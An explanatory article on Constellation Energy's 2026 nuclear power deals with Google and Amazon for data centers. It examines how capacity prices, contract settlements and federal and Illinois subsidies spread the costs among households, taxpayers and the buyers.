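# Who pays for the nuclear power that Google and Amazon buy for AI data centers

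## The parts of an electricity bill and the question the contracts raised

Between September 30 and October 6, 2026, Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear power company in the United States, agreed to sell electricity from its existing reactors to Amazon and then to Google, which both run many data centers. Both deals are 20-year power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's output or settle its price financially. The deals support almost 1.1 gigawatts of expansions at the plants, as Walton reported in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (2026). The extra power will go onto the grid run by PJM, a regional operator that serves about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC.

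Google's head of energy and power, Amanda Peterson Corio, wrote in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026) that "other grid customers bear none of the associated costs". Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, similarly said in a statement in World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) that private companies fund benefits that go to the whole grid.

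Even if the technology companies pay the full cost of the reactor upgrades, as Corio promised, other customers can still pay more. A household pays for a share of the whole electricity system, and some prices in that system change when a very large customer joins, even if that customer pays its own bill in full. Identifying which prices change, and who could prevent it, requires looking at each part of the bill.

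### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and capacity

A megawatt measures how fast electricity flows. A megawatt-hour is the amount that flows when one megawatt is kept up for an hour, and it equals 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit on a home meter. Google's contract supports 890 megawatts of added output, which would come to about 7.8 million megawatt-hours a year if the reactors ran without stopping. The real figure will be somewhat lower because reactors stop to refuel.

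Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour. The average US residential price in 2025 was 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Factors affecting electricity prices*, an explainer from the federal Energy Information Administration. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours in a month would pay about $156 at that price.

Yet a grid operator can't tell from the total over a month or a year how many power plants the grid needs, because supply has to match demand at every moment, including when demand is highest. Suppose two customers each use 8,760 megawatt-hours a year. One draws a steady megawatt, while the other draws four megawatts for a quarter of the hours, including hot afternoons, and nothing the rest of the time. The second customer needs four times as much generating equipment standing ready.

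This is why PJM pays power plants separately for energy, the megawatt-hours they produce, and for capacity, the ability to deliver power when demand peaks. Plants sell capacity by committing in an auction to be available in a future year, and a plant that runs only a few days each summer may depend on that income to stay open. A reactor runs nearly all the time and sells both energy and capacity.

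Data centers resemble the steady customer in the example, and they add to peak demand. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock adds about 100 megawatts to the hour of highest demand each year, plus any safety margin the grid operator requires.

The capacity auction also sets a single clearing price, so a new customer can raise everyone's bills even if it pays for all the capacity it uses. In a hypothetical example, households on a small grid need 100 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, or $10,000 a day. A data center then adds 10 megawatts of demand, and because supply is tight, the price rises to $150. The data center pays $1,500 a day for its capacity, while the households now pay $15,000 a day, $5,000 more than before, for the same 100 megawatts. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants, including old ones.

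Energy prices can behave in a similar way. When demand is highest, operators call on more expensive plants, which is why prices usually peak in summer, according to the EIA. Most households do not notice these hourly changes because they pay a rate that averages the cost over a season. They still pay for any increase, but later and spread over time.

### What the bill covers and who sets each part

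The table shows the five parts of a typical household bill in the PJM region, in a state where customers can choose their electricity supplier. Where the utility owns the power plants, the state commission has much more say over the first two rows.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The megawatt-hours that power plants produce | Sellers' offers in PJM's markets, under rules that federal regulators approve |
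| Capacity | Commitments to be available at times of peak demand | PJM's capacity auction, also under federally approved rules |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines that carry power over long distances | Federal regulators |
| Local distribution | Poles, wires and transformers that bring power to the home | The state commission, a city or a cooperative's board |
| Taxes and surcharges | Taxes, and programs that a state pays for through bills | State and local governments and the state commission |

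Sources divide an electricity bill into different numbers of parts. An opinion piece in Utility Dive from PJM's side uses three, combining generation and transmission into the one part where PJM plays a role. *Transmission Handbook Volume III* (2024), a guide from the Consumer Advocates of the PJM States for customers and their representatives, lists four main charges. Separating capacity from energy makes five. The separation is useful because many bills combine the two in a single "supply" or "generation" price per kilowatt-hour, so a customer whose capacity costs have doubled sees only that electricity has become more expensive.

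On average, generation makes up 58% of an electricity bill before taxes, transmission 13% and distribution 29%, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies. The association notes that the shares vary by utility. The generation share pays for the part of the system where data centers compete with households for the same power plants.

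Generation does not necessarily explain most of an increase in a bill. The EIA reported in 2025 that utilities' spending on distribution had overtaken their spending on both transmission and power production, as they replace and upgrade aging equipment. It also found that electricity prices had closely tracked inflation from 2013 to 2023, and expected them to outpace it through 2026. Some of that increase would have happened without new data centers. Blaming a higher bill entirely on AI, or on the replacement of old poles, is unjustified without checking which line went up.

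In the same data, industrial customers paid an average of 8.62 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, about half the residential price. The EIA explains that they cost less to serve because they use more electricity and can take it at higher voltages, so their price is close to the wholesale price. A large data center that connects directly to high-voltage lines is in much the same position. It makes little use of the neighborhood wires, but it shares transmission and generation with all other customers, so its owner has good reason to care about both.

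### Who does what

PJM directs the flow of power across its region and runs the wholesale markets, where power plants sell to utilities and other suppliers. It also plans the high-voltage network but owns none of it. PJM's *Keeping the Lights On* compares the bulk grid to an interstate highway that PJM monitors, while others are responsible for the local roads to homes and businesses.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM, along with wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. PJM needs FERC's approval for major changes to how it operates. FERC's *What is PJM and what does it do?* explains that FERC has this authority because the region's grid crosses many state lines, which makes wholesale sales on it interstate commerce. FERC has no authority over retail sales, such as a utility's sale of power to a home.

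A utility is the company that runs the local wires and usually sends the bill. State commissions regulate the retail rates of privately owned utilities, cities regulate those of municipal utilities, and rural cooperatives' own boards regulate theirs.

FERC directs people who are unhappy with their bill to their utility or local regulator. They can help with the cost of poles and wires, but not much with the cost of capacity, because a state commission has no power over PJM's auction or the price it sets, and generally has to let utilities recover wholesale costs that arise under FERC's rules. A commission can decide how to divide those costs among a utility's customers, and states have begun to use this power on data centers.

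PJM also has a market monitor, an independent body that checks whether its markets are competitive and reports on what they cost. The monitor doesn't set prices, but its data give it influence. It can recalculate an auction's results with some of the demand removed and publish the difference, which is about the best available estimate of what data centers add to costs.

Constellation is a competitive power producer with a 55-gigawatt fleet of nuclear, natural gas, oil, hydro, wind and solar plants, and a retail business with about 2.5 million customer accounts (Constellation, 2026). A competitive producer has no captive customers. No state commission guarantees it a return on a new turbine, and if the turbine costs twice the estimate, Constellation cannot ask a commission to add the overrun to household bills. The best reason to take Corio's claim seriously, within its limits, is that Constellation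 has no ordinary retail rate through which to charge the public for these upgrades, so it needed someone to agree to pay, and the technology companies agreed.

That independence also means that nobody caps what a competitive producer earns when market prices rise. If tight supply pushes up the price of capacity, every plant that sells at the new price receives that price, even if its own costs have not changed. Long-term contracts can fix part of a producer's income in advance, but the rest moves with the market.

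### Two kinds of state

PJM covers states with two quite different arrangements, and the same market price does different things to a household in each.

The reactors in the two contracts are in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Illinois, which all have retail competition. The local utility owns the wires and charges a regulated rate for them, but customers can choose which company supplies their electricity. Those who don't choose get a default supply that the utility buys on the wholesale market. Either way, the supplier buys energy and capacity at market prices or hedges against them, and the customer pays the supplier. Customers are therefore exposed to high market prices, though the risk of a bad investment in a power plant falls on its owners.

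In West Virginia, Kentucky and most of Virginia, the utility owns power plants as well as wires. The state commission reviews what the plants cost and sets rates that cover it, with a return for shareholders. Such a utility may still buy and sell through PJM. When the capacity price rises, it pays more for what its customers need and earns more from what its plants supply, and the two largely cancel out if it owns about as much as it needs. Its customers are therefore less exposed to the auction price, but they pay for the plants whether or not the plants turn out to be worthwhile. If the utility builds for a data center that never comes, the remaining customers may have to cover the cost.

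So a contract like Google's with Constellation needs no state rate case. Oracle's plan to take part of the output of the Point Beach reactors in Wisconsin, which is outside PJM, does need the state commission's approval. The approval process gives the public a hearing, and the need for approval is also a sign that other customers' money is involved.

### The argument in Al Jazeera

On October 30, 2026, a little over three weeks after the Google announcement, Al Jazeera published an opinion article by AlHasan AlSammarraie, a business founder, that asked who will bear the cost of AI's electricity. Evidence for its argument has to come from elsewhere, but the article usefully lays out the concern in steps, each of which depends on the one before.

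Computing hardware and AI models need less and less electricity for a given task, but AlSammarraie argues that these gains did not cut demand. If a task takes half the power and companies run three times as many tasks, total use rises by half. The contracts fit this view, since a company that expected efficiency to shrink its needs would have little reason to commit to 20 years of nuclear output. However, the contracts show only what the buyers expect, and the buyers could be wrong about demand in the 2040s.

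The companies' own dates support his next point, that new supply is slow to arrive. Constellation presents upgrades to existing reactors as the quick option because they avoid the delays of building a new plant and connecting it to the grid. Even so, Google's first upgrade is due by 2028 and its last before the end of 2032, and Amazon's added megawatts are due between 2030 and 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). If even the quick option takes this long, the data centers will be running for years before the new supply arrives.

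The article then discusses households, which already pay higher capacity charges. Its argument depends mostly on this step, which is also the easiest to check because PJM publishes its auction results. Prices have risen steeply since the auction of July 2024, but the results do not show how much of the rise comes from data centers. Plant retirements, changes to the auction's rules and delays in connecting new plants also push prices up.

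The last step in AlSammarraie's argument is that the companies' offer to bring their own supply is voluntary. The 20-year contracts bind Amazon and Google for the megawatts they cover, but the next developer can still connect a data center and rely on the common supply unless a rule prevents it. A FERC decision of October 2026 bears on that point. AlSammarraie therefore has good reason to say that a promise by some companies is not a rule for all of them. In the meantime, the value of the promise depends on how much new capacity it brings, and when.

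His argument runs mainly through capacity, but costs can reach other ratepayers by four routes:

1. The contracts, if their terms leave some of the reactors' costs or risks with other customers.
2. Public subsidies to the same reactors, which people pay for as taxpayers and not on their electricity bills.
3. Capacity prices, which rise for everyone when demand outruns supply, and which the added nuclear output might bring back down.
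4. Power lines and substations that utilities build to serve data centers and charge to a wider group of customers.

Studies of household bills try to measure the costs that reach households through these routes. FERC and PJM decide how to divide the costs at the wholesale level. State commissions and utilities do so at the retail level, including in states where the utility itself sells the nuclear power.

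## What Google and Amazon agreed to pay for

Corio describes the Google deal as an agreement "to fund nuclear reactor uprates". An uprate is an equipment upgrade that lets an existing reactor produce more electricity. But Constellation will spend the construction money. Google and Amazon have promised to buy electricity for 15 or 20 years, at prices the companies have not published. The reactors already produce about three quarters of that electricity.

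### The terms

Amazon signed first, agreeing to buy 690 megawatts for 20 years from Calvert Cliffs, Maryland's only nuclear plant, in a deal that Constellation (2026) announced on September 30. The plant's two reactors can now deliver 1,756 megawatts and produce roughly 40% of the power generated in the state, according to Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Refueling Outage Delivers Close to 90 Million in Upgrades* (2026). Constellation plans to add 190 megawatts, so Amazon would be buying a little over a third of the enlarged plant's capacity.

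Amazon also signed a related retail supply agreement with Constellation. Unlike a power purchase agreement, which covers a plant's output, a retail agreement covers the electricity a customer uses at its own meters. Large companies often want both, because buying a share of a reactor's output doesn't by itself supply a building elsewhere on the grid.

Google signed two contracts on October 6. The better-known one runs for 20 years and supports 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The New Jersey plant is Salem (Knapp, 2026, *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*). The other contract runs for 15 years and covers 2,700 megawatts from reactors that Constellation already operates in PJM.

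| | Amazon | Google, uprates | Google, existing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| Total megawatts | 690 | 890 | 2,700 |
| New megawatts | 190 | 890 | 0 |
| New output due | 2030 to 2032 | First by 2028, all before the end of 2032 | None |
| Constellation's announced investment | Over $3 billion | Over $4.3 billion | None |

The headlines mostly gave the size of the smaller contract, so the 2,700-megawatt one is easy to miss. Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026), which cites Constellation's own October 6 press release, puts Google's total at nearly 3.6 gigawatts, which matches the sum of the two contracts.

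Constellation will also pay Google. World Nuclear News reported that Constellation chose Google Cloud and Google's Gemini Enterprise software under an expanded five-year technology alliance, and that the two companies will jointly explore building new generation and storage. If they negotiated all this as one package, a high price for the software could offset a high price for the electricity, and an outsider could not judge how good a deal either side got from the electricity price alone.

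### How much of the output is new

Google and Amazon together contracted for 4,280 megawatts, of which about a quarter, 1,080 megawatts, is new generating capacity that would not exist without the projects. New capacity makes up 890 of Google's 3,590 megawatts (25%) and 190 of Amazon's 690 (28%).

That proportion is fairly high by Constellation's recent standards. Its contract with the retailer Walmart covers 176 megawatts from the Dresden plant in Illinois and helps bring about a 30-megawatt uprate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*. Only 17% of that output is new. Constellation has since begun to offer contracts that do not depend on uprates. After the company's third-quarter results, Martucci (2026) reported in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* that the chief executive, Dominguez, called the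 offer "a new way to pair the existing fleet with incremental capacity". The added capacity would come from batteries, other generation and demand response, in which customers agree to cut their electricity use when supply is short.

The 15-year contract for the other 3,200 megawatts covers existing reactors and adds no supply to the grid. Constellation says it keeps those plants economically viable "without taking resources off the grid". The second half of that claim is right, since the reactors will keep feeding the same network and households in Pennsylvania will not lose any supply because of the contract. But if Google builds 2,700 megawatts of data centers to go with it, the power to run them has to come from somewhere else on the system, because other customers were already using the reactors' output.

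There may be a smaller drawback as well. Companies that sell electricity to households also like to lock in prices for years ahead, and nuclear plants are well suited to selling such contracts. With 3,200 megawatts of existing output committed to two buyers into the 2040s, other buyers have fewer long-term sellers to choose from. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which could be negligible in a market as large as PJM.

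The claim about viability is harder to judge. A contract that prevents a closure preserves capacity, even if it adds none. But capacity prices have been high since the 2024 auction, so an owner seems to have little reason to shut a working, licensed reactor in the next few years. The contract is worth more to Constellation as protection against a later fall in prices.

Calvert Cliffs is a different case because its reactors would shut down in 2034 and 2036 without a license extension, according to Constellation (2025). In its proposals to Maryland that year, the company offered a 20-year extension "with customer support". World Nuclear News reports that the Amazon contract enables both the uprate and a longer operating life. If Constellation would otherwise have let the licenses lapse, Amazon's money keeps the whole plant running from the mid-2030s on, preserving nearly ten times the 190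 megawatts that the uprate adds. If Constellation would have renewed them anyway, the contract contributes only the uprate. Constellation had an obvious interest in telling Maryland that the extension depended on customer support, but the company probably would have renewed the licenses anyway, because owners of other US reactors have been renewing theirs. Dresden's two units, for example, received their latest extensions in December 2025.

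### How a reactor produces more power

A reactor's heat makes steam, which turns a turbine connected to a generator. Only about a third of the heat becomes electricity, so an owner who wants more electricity can make more heat or convert a larger share of it.

A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat might generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. If the operator loads fuel that supports 5% more heat, and the rest of the plant can handle the extra steam, electrical output rises to 1,050 megawatts. If the operator instead keeps the heat the same but installs better turbines that convert 34% of it to electricity, output rises to 1,020 megawatts. Doing both raises it to 1,071 megawatts.

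The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has to approve the extra heat. Each license sets a maximum thermal power, and an owner who wants to exceed it must apply for an amendment. The agency's staff then check whether the fuel, the emergency cooling and the containment building would still cope with an accident at the higher level, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The NRC sorts these applications into three groups:

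- Measurement uncertainty recapture, for increases of less than 2%. Operators have to run a reactor slightly below its limit in case their instruments are wrong. Better flow meters shrink that margin.
- Stretch uprates, usually up to about 7%, which use spare room in the plant's original design and mostly involve changes to instrument settings.
- Extended uprates, up to about 20%, which generally need major new equipment such as turbines, pumps, generators and transformers.

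An upgrade that only turns the same heat into more electricity does not raise the licensed limit. The owner can often do that work without an amendment, as long as it does not affect the plant's safety analysis.

Constellation attributes the added output in the Google deal to better "thermal and electrical efficiency", and Corio mentions turbines, steam generators and digital controls. Some of the 890 megawatts, though probably not most, may therefore need little NRC involvement. The total averages about 81 megawatts for each of the 11 reactors, or 8% of a typical 1,000-megawatt unit, and better turbines alone usually add a few percent. The planned increase at Calvert Cliffs is nearly 11%, which suggests an extended uprate or a mix of methods.

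Approval therefore affects the schedule. The NRC's calendar for 2027 includes Constellation uprates, according to the American Nuclear Society, and Google expects its first one by 2028. Amazon's contract also needs a second approval, to renew the Calvert Cliffs licenses. Even if the 20-year term had started on the day of signing, it would run to 2046, well after both licenses expire. The contract presumably covers what happens if the NRC refuses or delays the renewal, but the companies have not said how.

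The NRC rules on whether an uprate is safe, not on whether it is good value or who pays for it. No state commission reviews the spending either.

### What the upgrades cost

Google's uprates would cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, based on $4.3 billion for 890,000 kilowatts. The two newest US reactors, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion for about 2,200 megawatts, or over $13,000 per kilowatt. So the uprates look cheap by nuclear standards, but the $4,800 figure relies on Constellation's estimate of "more than" $4.3 billion, and most of the work has yet to be done.

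The same division for Amazon gives almost $16,000 per kilowatt, but that figure overstates the cost of the added capacity because the $3 billion pays for more than the uprate. Constellation's 2025 proposals to Maryland listed the uprate and the license extension as separate investments, and the Amazon deal supports both. Running a plant for 20 more years also requires a lot of routine replacement work. Constellation's most recent refueling outage at Calvert Cliffs included close to $90 million of upgrades, among them a $4.8 million transformer. If the company spent that much every year for 20 years, the total would be $1.8 billion, not counting the cost of adding capacity. Without a breakdown of the $3 billion, nobody outside the company can tell how much the 190 megawatts cost.

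To recover its investment in Google's uprates over the 20-year contract and earn a return of 8% a year, Constellation would need roughly $62 per megawatt-hour on top of fuel and other running costs. That is about $440 million a year, spread over the roughly 7 million megawatt-hours the uprates would yield annually if the reactors run 90% of the time. The 8% is a guess. A lower return or federal tax credits would reduce the amount needed.

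Google could pay part of it through a slightly higher price on the 2,700 megawatts of existing output, rather than all of it through the price of the new output. This may be one reason the companies signed both contracts on the same day, though they have not said so.

### How the payments work

In a physical power purchase agreement, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity and has it delivered over the grid. In a financial one, the seller sells its power and the buyer buys its power in the wholesale market as usual, and one pays the other the difference between the market price and a fixed price they agreed on earlier. The companies have not published enough detail to show which form each contract takes, but both forms have much the same effect on who ends up with the money.

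In this example of the financial kind, the fixed price of $80 per megawatt-hour and the market prices are invented. In a given hour, the reactor produces 100 megawatt-hours and the buyer's data center uses 100.

| | Market price $100 | Market price $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor's owner earns in the market | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Settlement | Owner pays buyer $2,000 | Buyer pays owner $3,000 |
| Owner ends up with | $8,000 | $8,000 |
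| Buyer pays the market for its own power | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Buyer's final cost | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The buyer ends up paying $80 and the seller ends up receiving $80, whatever the market price is. This is the "revenue certainty" that Corio says Constellation needs. A company that knows its income for 20 years can borrow more cheaply and commit to work that pays off slowly.

The first column of numbers in the table complicates the idea that the buyer is funding the upgrade, because the buyer receives money when the market price is above the fixed price. If prices in PJM stayed that high for 20 years, ordinary market sales would cover the cost of the uprates, and Google would come out ahead for having signed. Google pays extra only if prices fall below the fixed price. Its contribution therefore works much like insurance, and its cost can't be known in advance.

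The settlement itself puts no cost on other customers, who are not parties to it. In the example, a company that supplies households pays $100 in the expensive hour and $50 in the cheap one, as it would have without the contract. But the settlement protects the data center's owner from high prices, and most households lack that protection. If a technology company's growth pushes up the price of electricity, the company can avoid paying the increase on the megawatts it has already contracted for.

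If Constellation sold all 4,280 megawatts at fixed prices and the reactors never stopped, a gap of $10 per megawatt-hour between the fixed and market prices would be worth about $375 million a year to Constellation or its buyers, depending on which price was higher.

The example leaves out price differences within PJM, which arise when transmission lines fill up. If a megawatt-hour costs $100 at the reactor but $110 at the data center, the buyer still receives only $20 and pays a net $90. A reactor in Illinois is therefore an imperfect hedge for a data center in Virginia.

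PJM pays for capacity separately from energy, so the buyer and seller have to agree on who gets that income. In the Walmart contract the buyer gets it. Constellation's announcement (2026) lists energy, capacity and environmental attributes, which are the right to count the power as carbon-free. If Google's and Amazon's contracts do the same, the buyers can use the reactors' capacity payments to offset their data centers' capacity charges. This would protect them from rising capacity prices as well as rising energy prices. If Constellation kept the capacity, it would collect the increase in capacity prices itself.

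### Who loses if something goes wrong

Constellation has disclosed that it will make the investments, how much it expects to spend and when it expects to finish, but not the contracts' prices or the clauses that deal with failure. Its annual report for 2025 and second-quarter report for 2026 came out before the contracts existed. What follows is therefore mostly inferred from how such contracts usually work.

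If the uprates for Google cost 25% more than planned, or about $1.1 billion extra, Constellation's shareholders would pay for the overrun under a simple fixed price. That is the usual arrangement, but contracts for big construction projects sometimes let the price rise with the cost of labor or materials, in which case Google would pay part of it. Either way, households would not pay for the overrun because Constellation is a competitive producer, so this is the part of the deal where other customers are best protected.

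Constellation could also respond to rising costs by dropping some of the upgrades. Because it has to pay for its own overruns, it has a strong incentive to cancel work that no longer makes financial sense. Whether the contract would allow this, and at what penalty, is unknown. The data centers would presumably go ahead without those upgrades.

Delay is worse for other customers than a cost overrun. If an uprate due in 2030 arrives in 2032, Constellation loses two years of sales and may owe damages to Google or Amazon. It may also have sold the expected capacity in a PJM auction, and would then have to buy a replacement or pay a penalty. Meanwhile, the grid is short of supply for two more years, and households pay any resulting increase in prices. No contract between a power producer and a technology company is likely to compensate them for that.

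Reactors sometimes shut down unexpectedly, and they also have to stop for a few weeks every 18 months to two years to refuel. In many power purchase agreements, the seller owes only what the plant produces, so the buyer has to purchase the rest at the market price. In others, the seller promises a firm quantity and has to cover any gap. Google's 15-year contract is supplied by a fleet of reactors, which would make a firm promise easier to keep because they don't all refuel at once. Amazon's contract depends on two reactors at one site. A long outage at either would raise market prices somewhat for everyone in the area, as it would have before the contract.

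A buyer could also stop paying. The contracts last well into the 2040s, though it is hard to imagine Google or Amazon defaulting as soon as 2027. If a buyer did default, Constellation would sell the same output into the market, and would lose or gain money depending on whether the market price was below or above the contract price. The reactors would still be useful, unlike a substation that a utility builds for one data center and nobody else needs. Lenders could lose money too, and the public may have a stake in those loans. On October 27 Constellation announced a conditional federal commitment to lend it up to $5 billion for expanding nuclear output, according to its *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*.

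### What "none of the associated costs" covers

The costs that Corio says other customers will not bear are those of the uprates: engineering, equipment, licensing, construction and interest. They should also include any grid work needed for the extra 890 megawatts, since PJM generally charges a plant's owner for the upgrades needed to connect it.

In that sense, the statement is probably true. But Google's promise adds less than it seems to, because Constellation's other customers would have been just as safe from an overrun if the company had done the uprates without a contract. The contract does make the uprates more likely, since Constellation may have been unwilling to spend $4.3 billion when market prices could fall before the work was finished.

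Other customers help pay for the new output, because some of the reactors' income comes from market sales. Those customers would have had to buy the electricity from some plant anyway, and the uprates do not raise the market price, so this is not a reason to fault Google.

The statement does not cover the costs that Google's data centers cause through capacity prices or new power lines, because those costs come from Google's demand and not from the uprates. Corio writes elsewhere in the same post that the new capacity comes "at no cost to other ratepayers", which is a promise about the supply, though a reader could easily think it covers the data centers too. The statement also does not cover the 2,700 megawatts of existing output, which have no uprate costs, or taxpayers, who may be the same people as the "other grid customers" but pay through their taxes.

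## What taxpayers contribute to the same reactors

Every reactor in the two contracts can earn federal tax credits, whoever buys its electricity. Illinois and New Jersey also supported some of the plants for years, with money collected through electricity bills rather than taxes.

Four Illinois plants will supply 450 of Google's 890 added megawatts, as Miller (2026) noted in *Roundup*. State support differed from plant to plant.

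| Plant | Buyer | State payments from electricity customers |
|---|---|---|
| Braidwood and Byron, Illinois | Google | Carbon mitigation credits, 2022 to May 2027 |
| Quad Cities, Illinois | Google | Zero emission credits, 2017 to mid-2027 |
| LaSalle, Illinois | Google | None |
| Salem, New Jersey | Google | Zero emission credits, 2019 to 2025 |
| Reactors in Pennsylvania | Google | None |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Amazon | None |

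### The federal credit for existing output

Congress created a tax credit for existing reactors in 2022 to discourage owners from closing them when power was cheap. An owner that pays repair workers the local prevailing wage can get up to $15 per megawatt-hour. Once the reactor earns more than $25 per megawatt-hour, the credit shrinks by 80 cents for each extra dollar, reaching zero at $43.75, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Tax Credits* (2025). These are 2024 amounts, which rise with inflation.

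A reactor that earns $35 per megawatt-hour is $10 over the threshold, so its credit falls by $8, to $7 per megawatt-hour. That is about $55 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time. With the credit, the owner receives $40 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $25, and $42 when it is $35. The credit therefore works much like a minimum price, with taxpayers paying the most when electricity prices are lowest.

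Under the statute, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, the receipts that reduce the credit include revenue from electricity and from related products and services, which should cover capacity payments. They also include most state support. Constellation (2025) reported lower income from the credit in the third quarter of that year because it expected higher receipts, so the reduction works in practice. Congress's tax estimators had projected that the credit would cost $13.1 billion over the five fiscal years to 2028. Higher electricity prices should lower that cost.

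A high contract price can save taxpayers money too, but only if the reactors would otherwise have earned less than about $44 per megawatt-hour. Suppose Google pays $60 for its 2,700 megawatts of existing output. If those reactors would otherwise have earned $35, the contract eliminates a $7 credit and saves the Treasury about $150 million a year. If they would have earned $50, the contract saves the Treasury nothing because they would not have received a credit.

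Current prices seem closer to $50 than $35. PJM's capacity price for 2027-28 is a record $333.44 per megawatt-day, worth about $14 per megawatt-hour to a reactor that runs around the clock. With that income, the credit disappears once energy sales bring in $30 per megawatt-hour. The credit also ends after 2032, well before Google's 15-year contract, so any saving would probably be small and last a few years at most.

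If the contract is a financial one, the statute does not specify whether the settlement with Google counts as revenue from electricity. In August 2025 the American Public Power Association asked the Treasury for guidance on what counts as gross receipts.

The 2025 tax law left this credit mostly unchanged. The House had voted to end it a year early, but the final law kept the 2032 date, according to the law firm McDermott's *Nuclear power projects gain momentum*. Owners under certain kinds of foreign influence lose the credit in tax years beginning after July 4, 2027, according to draft IRS instructions. This restriction is unlikely to affect Constellation.

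### Larger credits for the new megawatts

An uprate can earn a larger subsidy than the plant's existing output does. The owner can claim one of two federal credits for new zero-emission power, but only for the added capacity. The investment credit is worth 30% of the capital cost. The production credit pays $25 per megawatt-hour, in 2021 dollars, for ten years. Both fall sharply if the project does not meet labor requirements.

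The House version of the 2025 law would have denied the tax credit to nuclear projects that began construction after 2028. The final law lets them claim the full credit if they begin by the end of 2033. Constellation plans to finish the uprates for Google and Amazon before then, so they should meet the deadline.

If the whole $4.3 billion for Google's uprates qualified, the investment credit would be worth $1.29 billion. It would lower the amount Constellation would need to recover its investment from roughly $62 per megawatt-hour to about $44. The production credit would instead pay about $175 million a year, or $1.75 billion over ten years, before adjusting for inflation.

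Neither credit shrinks when electricity prices rise, so a high price from Google does not save taxpayers anything here. The contract makes the uprates, and therefore the taxpayer contribution, more likely to go ahead. Even if other grid customers bear "none of the associated costs", as Corio promises, taxpayers could cover close to a third of them.

Amazon's deal should attract proportionately less, because much of the $3 billion is probably for running Calvert Cliffs longer and not for adding capacity.

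### How Illinois customers got money back

Illinois's zero emission credits have supported Quad Cities and Clinton, another Constellation plant, since 2017. Customers initially paid $16.50 per megawatt-hour. The payment falls as market prices rise and can reach zero, but the plants never have to pay customers back.

Lawmakers got better terms in 2021. Exelon, which then owned the plants, had told them it could not run three of its six Illinois stations profitably, according to Shaw Local's *High energy prices, federal dollars turn nuke subsidies into ratepayer relief* (2026). The resulting law created carbon mitigation credits, which guarantee participating reactors a price based on an independent audit of their costs. For the year starting June 2026, that price cannot exceed $34.50 per megawatt-hour.

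The Illinois Power Agency's *Legislative Compliance Index* gives the formula. The agency subtracts the market value of energy and capacity, and any federal tax credits, from the guaranteed price. If the result is positive, customers of Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility in northern Illinois, pay the difference to the plants. If it is negative, the plants pay ComEd, which must credit the money to customers' bills.

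The market prices in this example are invented, and all amounts are per megawatt-hour.

| | Low prices, no federal credit | Low prices, full federal credit | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed price | $34.50 | $34.50 | $34.50 |
| Energy | $20 | $20 | $35 |
| Capacity | $2 | $2 | $14 |
| Federal tax credit | $0 | $15 | $0 |
| Result | Customers pay $12.50 | Customers receive $2.50 | Customers receive $14.50 |

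In the middle column, electricity is cheap but customers still receive money, because federal taxpayers have taken over the job of supporting the plants.

Shaw Local reported in April 2026 that ComEd customers had paid $795 million into the program and received more than $2.6 billion back. By May, their net gain had passed $2.126 billion, according to the Illinois Power Agency's *What is the Carbon-Free Energy Resource Adjustment on Your ComEd Electric Bill?* (2026).

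As much as $803 million of the gain was federal money. Tomich (2025) explained in *Nuclear credits a timely gift for Illinois electricity customers* that this sum came directly from tax credits that Constellation received for three plants and passed through. The program covers up to about 54.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so if the $803 million came from one year's output, it was nearly the full credit of $15 per megawatt-hour. Taxpayers across the country funded this benefit to northern Illinois.

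The refunds also vary from month to month. They were worth about 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in September 2026 and 0.115 cents in October, according to *CUB alerts ComEd customers of new power price* (Chilsen, 2026), from the consumer group Citizens Utility Board. A home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would have received about $14 in September and $1 in October. The refunds are largest when the other prices on the bill are high, so a large refund does not mean that electricity has become cheap.

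New Jersey's program had no such refund tied to high market prices. From 2019 until May 2025, customers there paid roughly $300 million a year to support Salem and the neighboring Hope Creek reactor. Constellation owns about 43% of Salem. PSEG owns the rest and operates both plants.

### What ends in 2027

The carbon mitigation contracts expire on May 31, 2027, and PJM's record capacity price takes effect the next day. If the program continued and market prices matched the last column of the table, refunds would total about $790 million a year. Without the program, Constellation keeps that money on any output it sells at market prices, while the buyer benefits from the high prices on any output Constellation has sold at a fixed price.

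The legislature could extend both Illinois programs. In early 2025, the head of the Illinois Power Agency told S&P Global that it was too soon to know if or when legislators would act. In September 2026, Chilsen still gave June 2027 as the end of the credit.

Corporate contracts would make an extension on the same terms harder. The Illinois formula uses market prices, whether or not the plant receives them. If Constellation had sold a reactor's output to Google at a fixed $60, it would owe customers a larger refund whenever the market price rose, but would earn no more from that output. It would have good reason to refuse an extension on those terms, or to exclude the contracted output from it.

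Constellation's contract with Meta for Clinton's full 1,121 megawatts starts in June 2027, just after the state payments stop, according to the companies' joint release on Business Wire. Capitol Fax's *Meta deal is Constellation's blueprint for four Illinois nuclear plants* (2025) reported that Constellation saw the contract as a possible template for four other Illinois plants whose subsidies end in 2027. All four now have corporate contracts for at least some of their present or future output, Dresden with Walmart and the other three through Google's uprate deal.

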